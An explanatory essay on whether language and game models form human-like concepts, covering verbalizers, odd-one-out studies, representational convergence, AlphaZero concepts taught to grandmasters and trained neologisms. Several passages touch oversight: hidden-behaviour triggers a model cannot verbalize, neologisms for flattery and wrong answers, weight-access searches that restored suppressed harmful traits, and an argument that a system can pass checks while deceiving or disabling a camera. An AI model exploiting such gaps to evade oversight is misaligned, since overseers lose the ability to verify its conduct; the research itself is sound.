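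Mismatches with human concepts are also harder to see in a verbalizer's output. A feature that responds to "the", "this" and "special" looks odd, which led researchers to ask what these words had in common. A verbalizer has to describe the same state in English, and its description will usually be fluent even if English has no good way to express that state. When an explanation accounts for 0.7 of the variance, nothing in the text shows that the other 0.3 is missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model can't put some information into words at all, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. A probe might still detect that information, but the NLA's explanation would give no sign that it was missing.

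## Comparing models' categories with people's and with each other's

Labels and NLA explanations both describe a model's internal state in words, and those words can hide a mismatch between the model's category and the human concept. Researchers can avoid this problem, at least at first, by comparing how people and models group the same things. In one design, people and a model judge the same items, for example by picking the odd one out of three objects, and researchers compare the categories implied by these judgments. In the other design, researchers give the same inputs to two models and check whether inputs that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in the other's.

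### Category boundaries and typical members

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how good an example of a category various things were. A robin, for instance, is a very good example of a bird, and a penguin is a poor one. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combined three of these studies into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories and compared it with the representations of more than 40 language models.

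They used k-means to sort each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. Their main score, adjusted mutual information, is 1 if the clusters and the human categories are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. Every model scored above chance, and the average score at the models' best layers was about 0.55. Size mattered surprisingly little, as BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, came close to modern models, so fairly simple statistics about which words occur together seem to be enough to group robins with sparrows and chairs with tables.

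The models matched people's judgments much less closely on which members are typical. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models, although BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best matched people's ratings less well than the input layers did. A cluster can therefore have nearly the same members as "bird" without having typical birds, such as robins, at its centre.

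This test may underrate the models. A language model's representation of "robin" has to help it predict all sorts of text, so that representation's similarity to "bird" is a very indirect measure of how typical a robin is. The same model might give sensible ratings if someone asked for them directly.

### The trade-off between compression and detail

Shani and colleagues also asked whose categories are more efficient. Their score for a set of items $X$ sorted into categories $C$ is

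$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\cdot\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

The first term measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's category narrows down which item it is. If eight animals form two groups of four, knowing the group halves the possibilities, which is 1 bit. A single group of eight gives 0 bits, and eight groups of one give 3 bits. The second term is the average squared distance between an item's representation $e_i$ and the centre of its category $\bar e_c$. Large groups keep the first term low but usually raise the second, because they contain more varied items. The second term is weighted by $\beta$, which is 1 here. A lower total means a more efficient set of categories.

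The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep apparently inefficient categories because these help them reason flexibly.

That may be true, but the comparison heavily favors the models. The second term measures distances between the model's own representations, and k-means searches for groups that make those distances small. Human categories would probably score worse however people's minds worked. A fairer test would also score both sets of categories in a space built from human judgments.

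### Choosing the odd one out

Odd-one-out choices are a good way to build such a space. A person sees three objects, such as a robin, a cow and an aeroplane, and picks the one least like the other two, without having to name a category. The studies below use THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 everyday objects. These objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, and researchers have collected usable human choices for 4.7 million of them.

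To explain the choices, an algorithm gives each object $i$ a list $\mathbf{x}_i$ of numbers, one for each dimension. None is negative, and a penalty keeps most of them at or near zero, much as in an SAE. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that someone picks $k$ as the odd one out. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of objects $i$ and $j$, which we get by multiplying their numbers on each dimension and adding up the products. The probability is then

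$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, which we could call "animal" and "flies". The robin is $(1,1)$, the cow $(1,0)$ and the aeroplane $(0,1)$. The robin has as much in common with the cow as with the aeroplane, so the cow and the aeroplane each have a 42% chance of being the odd one out. If people pick the aeroplane much more often, the algorithm can raise the "animal" values from 1 to 1.5, which increases the aeroplane's chance to 72%.

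The algorithm uses no information about animals or flying. People name the dimensions afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest values, so these dimensions are also discovered categories, though objects belong to them to different degrees. Researchers can apply the same procedure to a model's choices and compare the resulting dimensions with the human ones.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, did this with VGG-16, an older image classifier. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they used its activations to find the two most similar images in each set of three and counted the third as the odd one out. Twenty million of these choices produced 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. Twelve people then labelled the network's dimensions, using images with a range of values on each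 dimension, not just the highest.

Across all pairs of objects, human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations for the rest declined gradually. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people, rated each one as visual, semantic or mixed. Human dimensions mostly concerned what a thing is or what it is for. The network relied more on visual properties, such as being round, and on mixtures of visual and semantic properties, such as "green and organic".

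Mahner and colleagues found that one of the network's dimensions, which looked like a good match for "animal", cut across that category. It had high values for cages and mesh, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals, and very low values for some images that scored high on the human animal dimension. They had already checked the network's dimensions by highlighting the parts of an image that mattered, generating new images with high values, and editing images to change one property. All three checks had seemed to support the labels. The mismatch became obvious only when they compared the human and network values for the same objects. The network also often picked the same odd one out as people did while relying on quite different dimensions.

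### Splits, mergers and missing colours

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices each from GPT-3.5, which was given short descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which was given the pictures. They kept 66 dimensions for each model, the same number an earlier study found for people.

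| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions with a correlation above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |
| Dimensions that are easy to name | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Objects that the dimensions sort into the right one of 18 categories | 83% | 78% | 87% |

A correlation of 0.4 is a loose match, since one dimension then accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other. With an even looser cut-off of 0.2, people and both models shared 38 dimensions. Nearly all the dimensions were easy to name, including many that matched no human dimension, so being easy to name is poor evidence that people group things the same way.

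Several mismatches were splits. The human dimension for fluids corresponded to two in Gemini, one for fluids and one for containers. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock. People can make these distinctions too, but they seem to rely on broader categories when they compare random objects. Du and colleagues also describe a merger of the human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting" into Gemini's "insect-related". This is closer to an overlap than a merger in the sense used earlier, because insects are roughly the animals that people find disgusting, and the category leaves out both other animals, such as horses, and other disgusting things, such as rotten food.

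GPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colour or shape. Gemini had some for shape, but none for particular colours such as red, which matters to people. The test format may partly explain this, because GPT-3.5 was given general definitions, and a definition of an apple needn't mention that the one in the picture is red. When a language model was given descriptions of the particular pictures, its choices were closer to people's. GPT-3.5 and the Gemini model are also several generations old. But *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across about 4,442 words. Models agreed with people best on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and worst on features related to movement. Training on images improved the agreement.

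The results also depend on whether researchers use a model's answers or its activations. Du and colleagues measured the similarities among 48 objects both ways for Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images and text. The similarities based on its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, and those based on its activations at 0.42. The two sets correlated with each other at 0.38. For the text model Llama 3.1, answers and activations matched people about equally well, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.49. So a model can answer much as people do even when the distances between its activations follow a different pattern. Researchers train SAEs on activations, so human-like answers don't guarantee human-like features.

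### Whether models converge on one another

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They had found that better language models organise captions in a way that is more similar to how vision models organise the matching pictures. Such convergence would lend some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

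Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of this trend came from the way researchers measure similarity. Some popular measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. This gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck, with 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

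To correct for both, they shuffled the pictures so that each caption had the wrong one, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what scores unrelated inputs produce. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if $\tau$ is 0.50, and zero if $\tau$ is 0.60 or more.

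They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities among all the inputs at once. The correlation between its scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration.

Another measure considers only near neighbours. Let $A_i$ be the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in one model, and $B_i$ the same set in the other. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common, which for $n$ inputs is

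$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}|A_i\cap B_i|$$

With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, unrelated representations would score about 0.01, so calibration has much less chance agreement to remove. This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that models converge on which inputs are near each other. The 0.85 correlation means that agreement rises steadily with ability, not that models share 85% of their neighbours. The weaker result for the global measure doesn't rule out global convergence.

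*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global measures is misleading, because the local measure compares only which inputs are neighbours, while the global ones also depend on how similar the inputs are. The paper introduces a global measure that doesn't compare distances between models. It finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts how many links two models share. Agreement on these links also generally rose with ability, even after calibration. When the measure also required linked inputs to be about the same distance apart in both models, agreement fell and the trend flattened.

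Capable models seem increasingly similar in which things they represent as related, but much less similar in how closely. This matters for discovered categories because k-means depends on distances, so two models could give each item very similar neighbours and still produce different clusters.

### Features shared across models, and between images and text

Knowing that models' representations converge overall doesn't show which categories the models share. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* breaks the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and checks how often each one reappears across models. It reports that many dimensions recur. These are easier for people to interpret and more closely tied to differences between kinds of object, while the dimensions specific to one model have more to do with low-level visual properties. No single choice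 of architecture, training data or training goal explains which dimensions recur.

This is decent evidence that recurring categories are more likely to match human ones. But the more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted only 42% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, Du and colleagues estimated that even the best possible model could predict only about 67% of choices. The shared dimensions therefore achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over guessing.

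Images and text also share features only partly. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) studies SAEs that use one dictionary for both the image patches and the words in a vision-language model. On a measure of whether a feature responds to a single concept, standard SAEs scored 0.869 for text at one layer but only 0.492 for images. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but in one example, a feature for a park bench was also active on the surrounding grass. Someone who named that feature from text alone could easily miss that it responds to grass.

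Liao and colleagues reduced the problem by grouping neighbouring patches that the model treats as related, then training the SAE to use the same features within a group and different features across groups. The average overlap between features and the image regions they should cover rose from 0.516 to 0.594 at that layer. The change applied only to images, but the features also became somewhat more consistent on text. However, the method builds in the assumption that objects occupy connected regions, so the improvement is not evidence that a plain SAE would find objects.

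When a feature is found in one model but not another, the difference can also come from the SAEs rather than the models, since two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different features.

### Why models can agree with each other but not with people

Models may have similar categories because they have picked up real structure in the world, or because many learn from similar data and nearly all language models learn by predicting text. A feature for words that come before a mathematical noun phrase would help any language model predict text, so it could appear in all of them without matching any concept that people use. Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that two models could converge on a distinction with no adequate human description.

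The odd-one-out results contain a milder, real example. Mahner and colleagues found the bias towards visual properties in all five networks they tested, although it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions. Someone who compared only the networks might have mistaken their shared categories for the natural ones. Agreement between models is therefore most useful for ruling out accidents of training, and deciding whether a category is human still requires a comparison with people.

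### Similar judgments, different boundaries

A model can agree with people about how similar things are and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places. For example, two people shown ten shades of blue, ordered from light to dark, could agree on the odd one out in every group of shades, yet one could call the first three "light blue" and the other the first five.

Random triplets rarely test the boundaries between categories. If 1,854 objects fell into 18 equal categories, about 84% of random triplets would contain objects from three different categories. A model could do well by judging two tools more similar to each other than to a cake, and still separate fruit from vegetables differently than people do. The two kinds of agreement also don't always go together. Gemini shared more dimensions with people than GPT-3.5 did, but GPT-3.5's dimensions were better at sorting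 objects into familiar categories.

People don't fully agree on how similar things are or where categories end. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), participants comparing words in threes agreed with one another 75% of the time on average. Differences between languages are more systematic. The Korean verb *kkita* means to fit things tightly together. It covers putting a ring on a finger and a cassette in its case, but not putting an apple in a bowl, so it cuts across the English "put on" and "put in". Millions of people use this category every day, though it would look strange in a list of SAE features.

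Colour words show that such differences can have measurable effects. In 2007 Jonathan Winawer and colleagues found that Russian speakers were quicker to tell two blues apart when one was *goluboy* (lighter blue) and the other *siniy* (darker blue), while English speakers showed no such advantage. Suppose an SAE feature is active on exactly the five lighter shades in the row of ten, and Russian speakers would call those five *goluboy*. Compared with the English "blue", the feature has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, so it looks like a fragment of a human concept, but its F1 is 1.00 when compared with *goluboy*.

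## Cases where the discovered category had no human name

An English speaker who finds a feature for lighter blue can borrow the word *goluboy* from Russian. When no language has a word for a category, researchers can teach it to people through examples, as they have tried with chess players, or invent a word for it, as they have tried with language models.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

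AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the model's activations nevertheless contain many human chess concepts. Some of the similarity between human and machine categories must therefore come from the game itself. But AlphaZero also plays better than any person, so it may use concepts people don't have.

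Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that helps explain why it prefers one plan to another, and extracted directions as follows:

1. Take two versions of AlphaZero, one of them 75 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, and pick positions in which they disagree about the best move.
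2. Let AlphaZero search ahead from one of these positions. Record the line of play it chooses and a clearly inferior line that it considered.
3. Collect the activations at one layer for every step of both lines, and look for a direction along which the chosen line always scores at least as high as the inferior one.

In symbols, they looked for

$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every step } t,$$

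where $v$ is the direction, and $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step $t$ of the chosen and inferior lines. Keeping the sum of the absolute values in $v$ small leaves most of its entries at zero. A direction made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a real calculation also needs something like a minimum gap between the two sides. The researchers added inferior lines that branch off at later steps, which rules out more directions. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

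Finding a direction this way is weak evidence that it represents a concept, because the activations have 16,384 numbers and some direction will nearly always satisfy a modest number of conditions. Schut and colleagues expected many of their directions to represent familiar ideas or to apply to only one position, and they used two filters to remove these.

One filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each direction, the researchers collected new positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line also scores at least as high on that direction as an inferior line at every step. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

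The other filter was for novelty. It compared how well directions taken from two sets of games could reconstruct $v$:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

Here the $u_i^h$ are directions that span the activations from human games, and the $u_i^a$ are directions that span those from AlphaZero's own games. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 original candidates, 17 or 18 passed both filters.

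The evidence for novelty is indirect. At one late layer, activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for as many positions from grandmaster games. The raw positions spanned almost equal numbers, 728 and 730, so the difference isn't just a matter of AlphaZero's games being more varied. But AlphaZero's network produced both sets of activations, so the comparison doesn't measure what grandmasters know. A grandmaster could understand an idea but rarely have a chance to play it.

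Four grandmasters then took part, all current or former world championship title holders. The researchers thank them by name in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023): Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a label for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

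| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

### What four grandmasters can show

If each grandmaster had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, the chance of all four improving would have been one in 16, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence by the usual standards. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for any eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above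 zero, but this calculation treats the concepts as independent even though the scores come from only four people.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set could well have been somewhat easier. The grandmasters may also have learned a general habit of looking for strange moves, as anyone probably would after studying a dozen solutions in which the best move is strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that top players already look for unobvious ideas.

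A second group of players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. The researchers made this comparison only with student networks. Networks trained on a concept's positions learned the concept faster than networks trained on random positions. They also improved more on random positions, so some of the benefit was general even in the networks.

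Four of the best chess players in the world found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions. This doesn't show that they learned the particular concepts, or that weaker players could learn them. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

One of the more successful concepts shows how hard these categories are to name. A grandmaster solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the enemy king, so a few moves later AlphaZero could safely trade its queen for a knight and a bishop. In another position, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that helped it push a pawn away from its own king, against the usual advice about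 king safety.

Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics and the opponent's weaknesses for long-term purposes, but that description would fit much of good chess. They compared the concept with directions for human-labelled concepts and found the strongest links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmasters recognised many of the elements but found the combinations surprising, so AlphaZero may have been using familiar ideas in unfamiliar circumstances.

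### New words for a language model

Schut and colleagues didn't need to name the concepts, because chess players are used to learning from positions. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) invented new words, or neologisms, for Google's language model Gemma 3 4B. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. For each new word, the researchers added a token, started its embedding as a copy of an unrelated word's, and trained only those numbers.

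The training prompts were ordinary questions followed by "Give me a ... answer", with the new word in the gap. To teach the model a word for single-sentence answers, for example, the researchers paired these prompts with answers one sentence long. They then asked the model what the word meant, which they call *self-verbalization*. They tested its reply by substituting it for the new word in the prompt and checking whether the model behaved the same way.

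In an early experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for a new word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its lack answer about tiramisu mostly listed ingredients. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because both models treat it as a request for brevity, although people wouldn't expect them to.

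"Record", another of Gemma's synonyms for a word meaning a single-sentence response, had no effect, which is some evidence that adding just any odd word to the prompt doesn't shorten the response. The transfer to Gemini is less surprising because Google made both models and may have trained them on similar data.

For seven concepts, the researchers measured how much of the difference between the model's usual responses and the training examples each prompt reproduced:

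$$\frac{\text{score with the prompt}-\text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training examples}-\text{usual score}}$$

The training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" covers 65% of the difference ($(42.9-15.8)/(42.9-1.2)$). The table compares the trained words with two kinds of self-verbalization. The long descriptions are instructions Gemini wrote after reading Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word.

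| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
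| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The high score for long descriptions, 83%, doesn't mean the descriptions are accurate. The description for wrong answers told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, misspell things and be unhelpful. It scores 127% because following it produces answers even more wrong than the training examples, but it describes something quite different from an ordinary wrong answer. Gemini may also have picked up some concepts from the style of Gemma's answers rather than from what Gemma wrote about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word that increases the use of "like".

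Some of the odd synonyms may come from the existing words that the new words were copied from. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". In these cases, Gemma could have been mostly defining the original word, which would also explain why most synonyms had only small effects on their own.

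All seven concepts already had English names, so these experiments tested a way of communicating with a model rather than finding new categories. In another experiment, which came closer to a category without a familiar name, the researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. People can define that category but would struggle to recognise its members. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A new word can therefore pass a category from one model to another without any person learning to recognise its members.

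### Whether people need new words too

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that we need new words for models' categories. Its premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. The paper adds that we can't understand or control a model without referring to its categories, that familiar words for these categories mislead us, and that long descriptions are too clumsy to replace words.

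One objection is that the differences between human and model concepts will disappear as models grow, since larger models already share far more of our concepts than early ones did. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that small, meaningless changes to a prompt can still alter a model's response drastically, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap. AlphaZero is some evidence for both sides, because it learned many human concepts unaided and still found plans that grandmasters missed. But superhuman ability doesn't require new concepts, since, as Schut and colleagues point out, it can also come from raw computing power or from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge.

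A recent superhuman result in mathematics was expressed in a familiar vocabulary. Pierucci and colleagues describe how about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, with a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. People could check the result without learning a new language, although checking a proof is much easier than understanding it.

The claim that familiar words mislead us has better support. In 2017 OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its category "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours. Such a reminder is useful because a category can differ from the one its name suggests, as with the image network's "animal" dimension, which has high values for cages and mesh. But a feature's number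 in a dictionary could also remind us of this, without suggesting that anyone knows what the feature means.

The strongest argument against new vocabulary is that we don't need a word for a category if a description can explain it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a description may always be possible, but ask us to imagine describing a house every time we wanted to mention one. Without the word, we also couldn't form "courthouse" or "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words would be convenient, but it doesn't support the title of their paper, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary", because an inconvenient description still lets us understand something. The seven-concept experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Long descriptions did nearly as well as new words on average, but all of those concepts were already easy to describe in English.

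Even a description that people understand perfectly may not be enough to control a model. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained new words for harmful traits, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports, in three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They then trained each model on examples of the trait with only the new word as an instruction, mixed in good examples, and removed the word before use. When they used an English instruction in training instead, typing that instruction made 32% of one model's answers misaligned, compared with 0.1% after training with the new word.

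They also tried 21 kinds of prompt, including plain descriptions of the trait and translations. For sports and financial advice, none raised the danger score more than 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new word had become attached to a state that ordinary descriptions of the trait didn't reach. But an automated search with access to the weights found strange strings that restored much of the behaviour in two of the models, and the method failed for sycophancy and harassment.

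A new word for an unfamiliar category lets people refer to it but doesn't teach them to understand it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model could teach the category in conversation. They imagine a chess program that tracks what a player knows, introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", and designs puzzles around what the player finds difficult. Nobody has built this tutor, and the researchers acknowledge that the approach is less suitable for models that may be deceptive.

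### Why the features found so far look familiar

Another objection is that models don't seem to contain these unfamiliar categories. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models, and the ones they publish are mostly recognisable, such as places, grammatical patterns and programming errors. If models had many concepts unfamiliar to humans, we might expect researchers to have found more of them by now.

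Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. They argue that the search has been biased. Probes and fixed lists can find only concepts that someone has already chosen. SAEs avoid this limit, but researchers usually judge their features by whether people can name them, and labelling pipelines filter out many of the rest. The published features are therefore a poor sample of what models contain.

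This is a convincing reason to distrust the sample, but it isn't evidence that the missing concepts exist. We would see the same familiar features whether models had thousands of alien concepts that researchers had discarded or had none. A fairer test would sample features at random, before any filtering, and count how many affect the model's behaviour but are hard to describe.

A category that looks familiar can also turn out not to be. One neuron in GPT-2 responds to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". It seemed to respond to the word "stop" itself, but most uses of the word don't activate it. Closer inspection can also reveal a rule where there seemed to be none, as it did for the base64 feature.

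### What would count as a concept with no human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a representation that has no human counterpart:

- *Reproducible*: researchers can find the same internal structure again across a defined range of inputs.
- *Causally relevant*: changing the structure changes the model's later computation or its output.
- *No stable label*: the available methods of interpretation give a weak or changing account of its meaning, while the structure itself stays the same.

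The causal test compares the model's behaviour $Y$ with and without a deliberate change of size $\delta$ to the structure's value $Z$:

$$P\big(Y\mid do(Z=z+\delta)\big)\neq P\big(Y\mid do(Z=z)\big)$$

The *do* indicates that researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. Almost any large change to an activation will affect the output somehow, so they need to compare their change with random changes of the same size. To guard against chance results, Pierucci and colleagues recommend choosing the structure and the expected effect on one set of data and testing them on another.

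The lack of a stable label is the weakest of the three criteria, because it depends on how hard people have tried to find one. It may also be too easy to meet. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for individual labels are unreliable, so even an ordinary feature could seem to have no stable label. A blend of two ordinary concepts, of the kind that hedging produces, could meet all three, since several SAEs could learn the same blend, editing it would change the output, and no single label would fit. Before calling such a feature alien, researchers would need to check whether it separates into parts that people can name.

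No known case clearly meets the criteria. Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, such as a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected musical cadence and an exception in a legal rule. The "lack" effect is reproducible and changes the output, but "short answers" describes it well. The uncharacterised protein features might qualify, or biologists might not yet have named what these features detect.

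AlphaZero's concepts are probably the best candidates so far, since each applies to many positions and has only a vague description. But they come from one trained network, and causal evidence for them is missing. In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues showed that strengthening a concept's direction could help AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme. They tested this on strategic themes that people had already labelled, not on the concepts they taught to the grandmasters.

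A successful lesson is also difficult to use as evidence that a concept has no human counterpart. If having a concept means being able to apply it to new cases, a grandmaster who learned one of AlphaZero's concepts now has it, with or without a name, so the concept would have lacked a human counterpart only until the lesson. A stronger candidate would be a concept that AlphaZero demonstrably uses but that top players can neither describe nor learn from examples. The teachability filter may well have removed such concepts before any grandmaster saw them.

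## Why mismatched categories are a problem for oversight

Nobody has to understand AlphaZero's concepts to see that it wins, because the rules of chess settle who has won. People who oversee an AI system often have nothing so clear to go by. They want to know whether the system is deceiving someone or disabling a camera, and those are human concepts that the system may not share. The worry can be put as an argument:

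1. Overseers specify what they care about in human concepts.
2. The system represents the world in categories of its own.
3. To check the system against the specification, overseers need a translation between the two.
4. A translation that is right in every tested case can be wrong in a new one.
5. Therefore, a system can pass the check while doing what the overseers meant the check to exclude.

### The diamond maximiser

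Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website explaining AI alignment, illustrates the argument with a simple goal. A programmer wants a machine with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is precisely defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmer knows about atoms but not nuclei, and writes a program in which every hypothesis about the world is an arrangement of atoms. Each atom is an entry with a type, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal is to maximise the number of type-6 entries bonded to exactly four other type-6 entries.

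The real world runs on quantum physics, so none of the program's hypotheses is true. The one that fits best is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the program's camera. The program would try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe containing that computer, and it's hard to say what this would lead it to do in ours.

A program that could switch to a quantum model would have a different problem, because the new model has no type-6 entries to count. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. A person would decide that carbon had always meant nuclei with six protons, but according to Arbital, there is no known general formula for making that step. The translation also partly decides what the goal is when it has to settle questions that the old goal didn't.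 For example, it has to settle whether carbon-14 counts, since it has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. People face a similar question about whether "person" should cover chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities of people and lack others.

The problem could arise as soon as the program found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, even without new physics. A neural network has the problem from the start, because training produces its representation and the programmers have to find what in it corresponds to "diamond".

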